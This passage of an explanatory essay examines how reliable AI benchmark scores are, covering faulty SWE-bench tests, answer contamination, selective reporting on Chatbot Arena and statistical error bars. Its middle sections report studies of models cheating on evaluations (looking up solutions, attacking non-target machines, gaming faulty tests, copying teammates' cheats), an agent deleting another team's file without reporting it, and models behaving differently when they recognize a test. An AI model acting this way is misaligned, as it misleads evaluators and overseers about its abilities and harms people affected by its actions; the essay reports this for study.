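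The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 items that the filter passed. It could also be lower, because the engineers saw only suspicious items and could consult the filter's analysis after forming a first opinion. Outsiders cannot settle the question because, as Ganhotra objects, OpenAI published its findings from both audits but not its verdicts on individual items.

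### Which way each fault moves a score

The second audit describes four main faults. *Overly strict tests* lower scores by failing correct work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives the example of a date form that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. A fix that returns what the user typed stops the crash, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0". An *underspecified prompt* also lowers scores, because it omits something the tests check for, such as the two unmentioned bugs above.

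A *misleading prompt* also lowers scores, because a model loses points for following the instructions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The instructions specify a list of drugs in a notation for chemical structures, but the grader checks for drug names.

*Low-coverage tests* raise scores because they check too little. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Django must pass a database password to another program as text. The original test uses only a password that is already text, so 25 AI-written fixes passed even though they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

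Three of the four faults lower scores, but a model can still do well on a benchmark that has them. If 34.1 percent of SWE-Bench Pro is broken and a model passes 80.3 percent, then at least 14.4 percent of the items are both broken and passed. The engineers named low coverage, the one fault that doesn't lower scores, as the main fault in only 9.4 percent. So the model must have passed some items despite strict tests or bad prompts, through memory, luck or a good guess about what the maintainers would do.

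Faults that push in opposite directions can partly cancel out. In an invented example, two models attempt the same 100 items:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes that are really correct | 70 | 62 |
| Correct fixes that strict tests reject | −10 | −4 |
| Wrong fixes that lax tests accept | +8 | +12 |
| Published score | 68 | 70 |

Model A's score is only two points too low, although the grader judged 18 of its fixes wrongly. Model B has memorized some of the original function names, so the strict tests reject fewer of its correct fixes. The lax tests also accept more of its incorrect ones, and it ranks first although it solved eight fewer problems. A total score can therefore be about right while the ranking is wrong, and correcting only one kind of fault may make the total less accurate.

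Yu and colleagues used AI to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified, covering code that the original tests never ran. They also generated plausible but wrong fixes and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 fixes from the top 30 systems that had passed the original tests, or about one in five. Scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The leader's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

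Aggarwal and Hu looked for tests so strict that they could reject correct fixes. They had two AI models read each issue and its tests, and flagged the item if both models judged that a reasonable, correct fix could fail. On items whose quality was already known, this method caught 89 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the good ones. It flagged 23 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's public items. On Verified, it flagged 85 percent of the items that none of the top 30 systems had solved, but only 5 percent of those that nearly all had solved. After an AI model loosened the flagged tests, 61 percent of 2,186 previously failed fixes passed. Counting those fixes as correct would add 33 to 60 solved items to each system's total, or about 7 to 12 percentage points.

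The two corrections are of similar size, but subtracting one from the other would not give a true score, because the studies may have used different lists of top systems and both relied on AI-written tests, which can also be unfair. The test with a numeric password is arguably too strict, since the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarize it, does not mention such passwords. Tests can also be loosened too much. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the AI model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the failed fixes passed, so some of the 61 percent are probably wrong too. Even a correct test result does not establish that a fix is good enough to accept. METR (2026), a group that measures AI capabilities, found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing fixes.

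Removing faulty tests does not always change a benchmark's rankings. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined a benchmark of 98 larger coding tasks, 25 of which had a test that depended on a name or file location the model could not have inferred. Parts of the software with such a test failed in 80.6 percent of runs, compared with 48.4 percent for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests left the overall ranking largely unchanged, although they had favored systems that reproduced the original names.

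### How answers leak and how testers find out

Contamination can happen unintentionally because developers train models on huge collections of public text and code, and every SWE-bench item comes from public code. Each item's fix is in the project's history, and the release notes may describe it. Brand and Denain add that half of SWE-bench Verified's items date from 2020 or earlier and that nearly half come from Django, so they have had many chances to end up in training data. A model can also find an answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

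The most direct way to detect contamination is to prompt the model for the answer, as OpenAI did. If it reproduces a long fix word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that fix. If it can't, it may still have memorized the one function name it needs. The prompts can also accidentally reveal the answer. GPT-5 had access to the original fixes while it prompted the other models, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints.

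Testers can also compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. A model that has memorized answers should do better on the older items. Jimenez and colleagues tried a version of this in 2023, giving each model the files that needed editing. Claude 2 solved 4.87 percent of the items from before 2023 and 4.23 percent of the later ones, and they found the small difference reassuring. But with scores this low, even a real effect would have been hard to see. The method also requires old and new items to be equally difficult. It no longer works on the original SWE-bench, because every item dates from 2023 or earlier, before the cutoff of a model trained in 2026.

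A third method is to rewrite the items. If a model's score falls when the tester changes the details but not the difficulty, some of the original score came from memory, as with the new problems written in the style of GSM8K. Word problems are easy to rewrite, but software tasks take much more work because a new bug needs new code, a new fix and new tests. Researchers with access to the training data can instead compare a model's performance on benchmark items that closely resemble that data with its performance on items that don't. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two older coding benchmarks and found gaps in performance of 32 to 62.5 percent. Part of such a gap may not be due to memorization, since training on common kinds of problem also helps a model solve new problems of the same kind.

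Overly strict tests can inadvertently help detect leaked answers. If a test requires a specific name that the task never mentions, a model that uses it may have seen the solution. GPT-5.2 aroused this suspicion by solving 31 near-impossible items. Such a pass is not proof of a leak, however, because coding agents apparently tend to make the same choices as the maintainers. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four items for unstated requirements that nearly all the leading systems had met.

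### What private and refreshed tests can fix

License terms have not kept SWE-Bench Pro free of contamination. In February 2026 OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination there than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. By April, according to Ganhotra, OpenAI was noting evidence of memorization alongside its own published score.

A private test set offers better protection, since developers can't train on code they can't obtain. But it also prevents outsiders from finding faults. OpenAI could audit the 731 public items because Scale AI had published them. The 858 private items are meant to mirror the public ones, so they may well have similar faults. Benchmarks that developers keep in-house are even harder to assess. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which the company reported 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 without disclosing what the items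 were or how it had vetted them. Using a private test set can also make it less private, because a tester who runs a model through its developer's online service sends the developer the questions.

Scores on private items are also hard to compare with scores on public ones. GPT-5 solved 15.7 percent of the private SWE-Bench Pro items, which come from purchased code. It solved 25.9 percent of the public items in runs with a 2-dollar spending limit, but 41.8 percent in the main results. The gap between public and private scores might be due to memorized answers, but it might equally be due to harder private code or different limits. Different limits alone may explain the 16-point difference between the two public results.

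Refreshed benchmarks rely on new questions rather than secret ones. LiveCodeBench collects dated programming problems, so testers can choose those that appeared after a model's training cutoff. But the problems are no longer new once developers next collect training data. Scores from different months also come from different questions, and every batch needs checking. Producing tasks quickly by automation can bring back the faults of the original SWE-bench. When Ding checked four further benchmarks, hidden requirements affected a third or more of the tasks if the descriptions were release notes or AI-written summaries, but almost none if people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write tasks specifically for new benchmarks, which is slower and more expensive.

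### Checking benchmarks with AI

Benchmarks in other fields have needed repairs too. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, soon attracted follow-up audits, which Tu and colleagues say led to a revised version called HLE-Verified. When a stored answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. If 10 percent of the stored answers in such an exam were wrong, a perfect expert would score 90 percent, and a model could score higher only by giving some wrong answers.

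Tests that run code are harder to check, because the instructions and the grader may each look fine until someone compares them. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard to make this comparison. It gives an AI model a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and technical setup, and asks it to find contradictions among them. Human experts then decide which contradictions are real.

In ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Nine subject experts had helped review the tasks before publication. Because BenchGuard found these faults itself, they do not show how many it missed. A second trial gives a better idea, because experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks in BIXBench, a biology benchmark, to address 24 problems. Five AI models together identified 20 of these problems (83.3 percent), and the best single model identified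 13. All five also noticed that one reference solution silently left out two biological samples that the instructions never mentioned, which the experts had not corrected.

Checking all 50 tasks with five models cost less than 15 dollars and took under 12 minutes. The models produced 383 findings, many of them duplicates or minor warnings. In less than an hour, Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that did not match the experts' revisions and were left with five strong new suspicions.

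Counting every flagged task as a success can make such tools look more accurate than they are, because a tool may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study of AI auditors, Task Verification Bench, in which this way of counting inflated the detection rate for known faults by up to 54 percentage points. BenchGuard's 83.3 percent is based on a stricter standard, because a finding had to identify the same underlying cause as the experts' revision.

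## How developers and models adapt to a known test

A benchmark with fair tasks, an accurate grader and secret answers can still produce scores that are too high, because developers and models adapt to it. A developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. A model can cheat on the task, or recognize the test and behave differently from how it would in real use. The general problem, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, is known as Goodhart's law.

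### Publishing the best of many tries

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a model, each of which would score 70 percent on a benchmark with unlimited items. A real benchmark has a limited number, so chance moves each measured score up or down, typically by about 2 points (the standard error). If the developer tests all ten and publishes the highest score, that score will be about 73, because chance will probably have raised at least one variant's result.

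If the errors follow a bell curve, and Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x standard errors, then the chance that all n errors are below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. This formula gives the average largest error, which for ten variants is 1.54 standard errors, or 3.1 points. A rival model with a true score of 72 that is tested only once will lose to the 70 percent model about two times in three.

| Equal variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, standard error of 2 points | The same, standard error of 10 points |
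|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 20.0 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, then the most influential ranking of language models. Visitors to the Arena type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent. The Arena let a few companies test private variants of their models without publishing every result. No academic laboratory appeared to be doing this. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

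Singh and colleagues couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so they did not measure how much Meta gained. Instead they entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unsurprising. They also entered two versions of a larger model that did well on different benchmarks. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

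The paper's simulation is less helpful because it is reported inconsistently. One passage says that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points, and another says that testing 20 adds about 50. The paper discloses that most of its authors worked for Cohere, a company with models on the leaderboard.

When the variants really differ, part of the gain is real, because the winner is probably better at pleasing Arena voters, but that skill may be of little use elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of Arena-style questions. Its win rate rose from 23.5 percent with no Arena data to 49.9 percent when it made up 70 percent of the training mix, but the model improved little on other tasks. Companies with many models on the Arena also collect more of this data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it.

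Developers can also choose favorable settings. GPT-5 had two scores on the public SWE-Bench Pro items, from runs with different limits, and a company could report only the higher one without saying anything false. In its preview report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead plotted performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. Buyers can then find the score for the effort they are willing to pay for. But the developer still chooses which benchmarks to report and can leave out any on which its model did badly.

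Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. The equivalent for benchmarks that developers run themselves is preregistration, in which the developer states before the test which model, settings and benchmarks it will use, then reports all the results. This works only if the developer hasn't already run the test, because a company that has run a public benchmark fifty times in private can preregister the version that did best. Testing that version again on new items removes the part of its score that came from luck, though it costs more and uses up items. Retesting doesn't help if the developer trained the model to do well on that style of question.

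### Cheating on the task

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Researchers also call this reward hacking. It differs from accidental leakage of answers because the model does something during the test to score the point. A model can cheat in this sense without intending to deceive.

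AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines cybersecurity tests in which a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. The tests limit how models may do this, but some models searched the internet for published solutions or attacked machines that were not the target. Every model cheated in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates from 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, based on 475 runs per model. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others.

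These rates count attempts to cheat, and a failed attempt doesn't raise a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, measured the effect on scores by checking 1,518 runs in which 22 models each tried 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were illegitimate. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, for instance, found it in 0.3 percent of its logs from the benchmark Cybench.

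The lower figure is not an exact measure of the models' ability either. Kouremetis did not count a task as solved if the model looked up the answer, but the model might have solved it honestly if it had no other choice. To find out, a tester would have to close the loophole and run the task again.

Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. With the strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

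The main remedy is to read the transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during each run. AISI does this by hand for every capability result it publishes and believes no successful cheat remains in its figures. It also uses an AI monitor, which it tested against known cases of cheating, but the monitor misses some. Asking the models is less reliable. When AISI asked about cheating attempts, models did not consistently acknowledge them and described them as wrong less than half the time.

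Reading takes time, and evaluators often have little before a model's release. AISI says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the news site Forkast reports that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in that model than in any public model it had previously evaluated. To reduce the need for human judgment, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in a popular set of computer tasks so that a program can detect when a model takes one. The program can detect only the planted shortcuts, so finding cheats that nobody foresaw still requires a human reader.

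### How much cheating depends on the setting

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat. Agents are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps, and here they do ordinary work in 25 private scenarios. A model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of 20 models, at 0.8 percent. The highest was 62.8 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

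The tracker can separate the best models from the worst, but it can't reliably rank the best ones. The rate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

An agent that rarely cheats on its own may cheat often when it can see other agents' work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could pass only by writing code to game the test, which the instructions forbade. It could also submit honest code and fail, or report the fault. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments that varied what the agents could see of each other's work.

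Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work and 7 percent of those working alone. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents with no labels on the work, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

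One sentence in the instructions greatly changed how often agents cheated. When Vaid told lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else's work. In comparison, 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and were not given that sentence. Two testers who describe the grading slightly differently could therefore report very different cheating rates for the same model.

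The habit did not always last. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the figures don't measure how often cheating would spread this way at a company. An extreme case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR later investigated the incident.

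Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test would accept, it reported the faulty test instead. Gray Swan reports a cheating rate of 4.1 percent for the same model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports about 30 percent on another cheating benchmark. A buyer who saw only one of these rates could mistake it for a fixed trait of the model.

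### Recognizing a test

In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it (Nolan, 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’*). Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The simplest way to measure it is to count the runs in which a model mentions a test in its answer or written reasoning. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so researchers with white-box access look for signs of recognition in its internal activity.

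In 2026, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. Anthropic also found signs of it that year in 43 percent of transcripts from its automated behavior tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists greater evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra among its main findings, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

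The two percentages measure different things. For Anthropic's, an investigator examines the model's internal activity and an AI judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10. Only transcripts rated 6 or above count, meaning the awareness appears to have affected something the model chose to do. In another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

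Without such an estimate, the rate of awareness can't be used to correct a score. Suppose a model recognizes the test in a share *a* of runs and misbehaves at rate *q* in those runs and at rate *p* in the others. The tester will measure

*aq* + (1 − *a*)*p*.

If the model never suspects a test in real use, its true rate is *p*, and the test understates that rate by *a*(*p* − *q*). With invented rates of 6 percent for *p* and 2 percent for *q*, and with *a* at 43 percent, the test would measure 4.3 percent instead of 6. If *p* and *q* are equal, awareness doesn't affect the measurement. If *q* is larger, the test makes the model look worse than it is.

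To measure *p* and *q*, a tester needs to run the same scenario with and without a cue. Comparing aware runs with unaware ones would not work, because models may recognize a test more easily in stranger scenarios, where they might behave differently anyway.

In a small experiment, peralice tested models in an environment with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line in the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". Adding the line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent, but the older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also almost never cheated in most of peralice's other artificial environments, but it did cheat on a task from an ordinary benchmark that had accidental, exploitable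 flaws. If that pattern holds, tests with planted shortcuts will underestimate how often such a model cheats.

Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they made similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results substantially if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them substantially if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose themselves.

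The two experiments may be compatible. The line peralice added says the benchmark measures behavior, which comes close to stating its purpose, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that rather than to being told it was in a test. Models also guess a test's purpose wrong quite often. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely mistaken in about 70 percent of the samples where it tried to work out what the test was measuring, according to Forkast.

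Awareness of being tested changes behavior in at least some tests, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) also say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, but it can raise or lower a score. Hsu and Arnesen's result is convenient for OpenAI, which published it, because it suggests that the models are safer than their test scores. The result also depends on the researchers' judgment of which real decisions were comparable to those in the test.

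### Tests drawn from real use

A test made from real requests should be harder to recognize, and developers have begun to build such tests. With GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported results on conversations modeled on difficult examples from its own users. It chose cases that earlier models had handled badly and warned that the error rates did not represent average use. Such results can show whether a new model handles those cases better, but not how often a typical user will encounter a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation, based on internal coding work, that the company uses to forecast misbehavior after release. OpenAI also cautions in the card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

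Real requests have limits as test material. The developer holds most of them and often can't share them for privacy reasons, so outsiders can rarely repeat the test. The requests also reflect what people asked the previous model to do. When a new model can do more, people will give it new kinds of work that the old requests don't include.

The clinic with the message-sorting assistant could build its own small test by taking old messages from its queue, having nurses agree on the right labels, and running the messages through the assistant exactly as new ones arrive. Little in the input would distinguish the test from normal use, and the software company could not pick the best of ten results. But a few hundred old messages may include only a handful of real emergencies.

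## Sampling error, rare failures and hostile users

If the clinic tested its assistant on 500 old messages and then on 500 others, it would get two slightly different scores, even if neither the assistant nor the patients had changed. Any score from a limited number of items is an estimate of how the system would do on all the items the testers might have picked. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to apply this idea to language models by treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set. The formulas are standard statistical ones that pollsters also use.

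### How precise one score is

The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the value it would have with unlimited items. If every item is simply right or wrong, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of items. For a model that scores 80 percent on 500 items, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent interval of about ±3.5 points, from 76.5 to 83.5. Intervals calculated this way should contain the true value in about 95 of 100 tests. Halving the width takes four times as many items.

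The formula is unreliable on small tests. A model that gets 20 out of 20 would have a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about its true accuracy. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that the usual error bars are generally far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, and they recommend other methods.

An AI grader that favors one system's style is likely to do so throughout the test, so adding more items doesn't reduce the resulting error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that only adding more graders reduces it.

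### Comparing two models

Suppose a rival model scores 78 percent on a different set of 500 items. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. The interval is about ±5 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be due to chance.

The comparison is more precise if both models answer the same items, because an unusually hard set then lowers both scores. Suppose that exactly one of the models is right on 10 percent of the items, which is 50 of the 500. To finish 2 points ahead, the first model must win 30 of those 50 and lose 20. The standard error of the difference is now

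√((d − g²)/n),

where d is the share of items on which the models disagree and g is the gap between their scores. With d at 0.10 and g at 0.02, the interval is about ±2.8 points. That still includes zero. A fair coin tossed 50 times would come out at least as lopsided as 30 to 20 about one time in five.

Testers can work out in advance how many questions they need. With this much disagreement, Miller's formula gives about 1,950 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point gap. Miller calculates 969 for a 3-point gap under similar conditions and suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

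Readers of a leaderboard rarely know how often two models disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's own score. For scores near 80 percent on 500 items, a lead therefore needs to be more than about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. Readers can check this using only a published score and the number of items, which is useful because most benchmark papers make no statistical comparison.

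### Items that resemble each other

These formulas assume the items are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. DROP, for instance, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping for an Anthropic model, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

If items come in groups of m, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by a factor of

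1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results on items from the same group. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school mathematics problems from templates. The correlation was about 0.74. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the factor is 7.7, so 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones.

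In repeated samples of 100 problems from ten templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 when all 100 problems came from different templates. The increase is larger than the formula predicts because 100 templates made up much of the available pool, which made those samples unusually precise. Ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals for the ten-template samples contained the right score only 51 percent of the time.

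The effect can also be small. In SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project have little in common, and Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects provide about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

### These items or the wider task

A model can also get different scores on the same items, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each, making 60,000 attempts in total. With identical settings, an agent's best and worst scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Some variation remained even at the setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of the text and then tried different solutions.

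Testers can average out this variation by repeating the test, but repetition doesn't add new items. For M items with N runs each, the variance of the score is

v/M + q/(MN).

Here v measures how much the true success rate varies between items, and q is the average random variation on a single item. More runs shrink only the second term. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure was 7.3.

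The benefit of repetition depends on what the tester wants to know. The table applies an example of Miller's to a 500-item benchmark. In the example, success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so v is 1/12 and q is 1/6.

| Runs of each item | 95% interval for these 500 items | 95% interval for the wider task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.6 points | ±4.4 points |
| 10 | ±1.1 points | ±2.8 points |
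| 100 | ±0.4 points | ±2.6 points |

In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call these two targets "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy" and want evaluators to state which one they are estimating. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

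The report also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model on the results of 22 language models. Like the educational-testing formula that Desai and colleagues used, it estimates each language model's ability and each item's difficulty. According to NIST's summary of this work, *New Report*, the method usually gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions about the data. NIST presents it as one promising approach and does not prescribe a single formula.

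Repeated runs are most useful for comparing two models, because pairing their results item by item already removes much of the error from the choice of items. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

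Benchmark results generalize at most to the population of tasks that the items represent. Milletarì and Kundu caution that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If a benchmark consists of medical exam questions, its error bars don't account for the difference between those questions and a clinic's messages.

### How an average hides unreliability

A system that gets each step of a job right 90 percent of the time, independently of the other steps, will complete an eight-step job correctly only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). Its 90 percent average per step can therefore make it seem much more reliable at the whole job than it is.

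A system's average success rate isn't enough to work out how often it will succeed at the same task eight times in a row. A system with a 90 percent chance of success on every task will do so on about 43 percent of tasks. A system that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth has the same average, but it will do so on 90 percent of tasks. Testers can only tell the two apart by repeating each task.

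In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts and completed 47.5 percent of tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts but completed only 17.6 percent of tasks all 20 times. The gap between the two models was therefore about 9 percentage points in average success and 30 in consistent success. If Claude Opus 5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row, so its failures must be concentrated in particular tasks. A company could identify those tasks and assign them to people.

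Retrying can make up for some inconsistency. One smaller model in the same study, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in about half of its attempts but solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 tries. However, a retry helps only if someone notices the failure. Many failed attempts ended normally after the model had changed a record, and retrying doesn't necessarily undo a change such as a refund to the wrong customer.

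Coding tests have similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), models scored two to three times lower when they had to succeed in all three attempts than when one success was enough.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their overall measure of reliability includes whether repeated attempts agree, whether results hold up when the tester rewords an instruction, and whether a model's stated confidence matches its success. Many models handled simulated technical faults well but were sensitive to rewording.

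The measure of agreement between attempts is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the success rate on a task. It is 0 for a task that a model gets right half the time, and 1 for a task that it always or never gets right. A model that fails every time would therefore score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, one of which had just 26 usable tasks. Rabanser and colleagues exclude harmful actions from the overall score because an average could hide a system that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent.

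### What zero failures can show

A serious failure may be so rare that testers never see it. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 trials, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent, and it falls as p rises. Testers who see no failures in 1,000 trials can therefore rule out rates above about 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. By the rule of three, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n at the same confidence level. A rate of 0.3 percent would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses.

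The true failure rate may be much lower, or even zero, but testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that it is below one in a million. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours as a model for AI, but nobody could confirm a rate that low by flying planes and counting the errors.

The clinic has the opposite problem, too few trials, because only real emergencies can show whether the assistant misses emergencies. If the clinic's old messages include ten emergencies and the assistant catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The shortcut gives 30 percent because it is less accurate for small samples. Writing a hundred versions of each of the ten messages wouldn't produce 1,000 independent trials. The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way in the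 test as in real use.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

An ordinary test tries a query once and records whether it produced the unwanted behavior. To learn more from each query, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that it would produce that behavior, either by submitting it hundreds of times or by calculating how likely the model was to give a particular reply. A query that causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts looks harmless in an ordinary test, but a widely used system will receive many such queries and some that are more likely to cause a failure.

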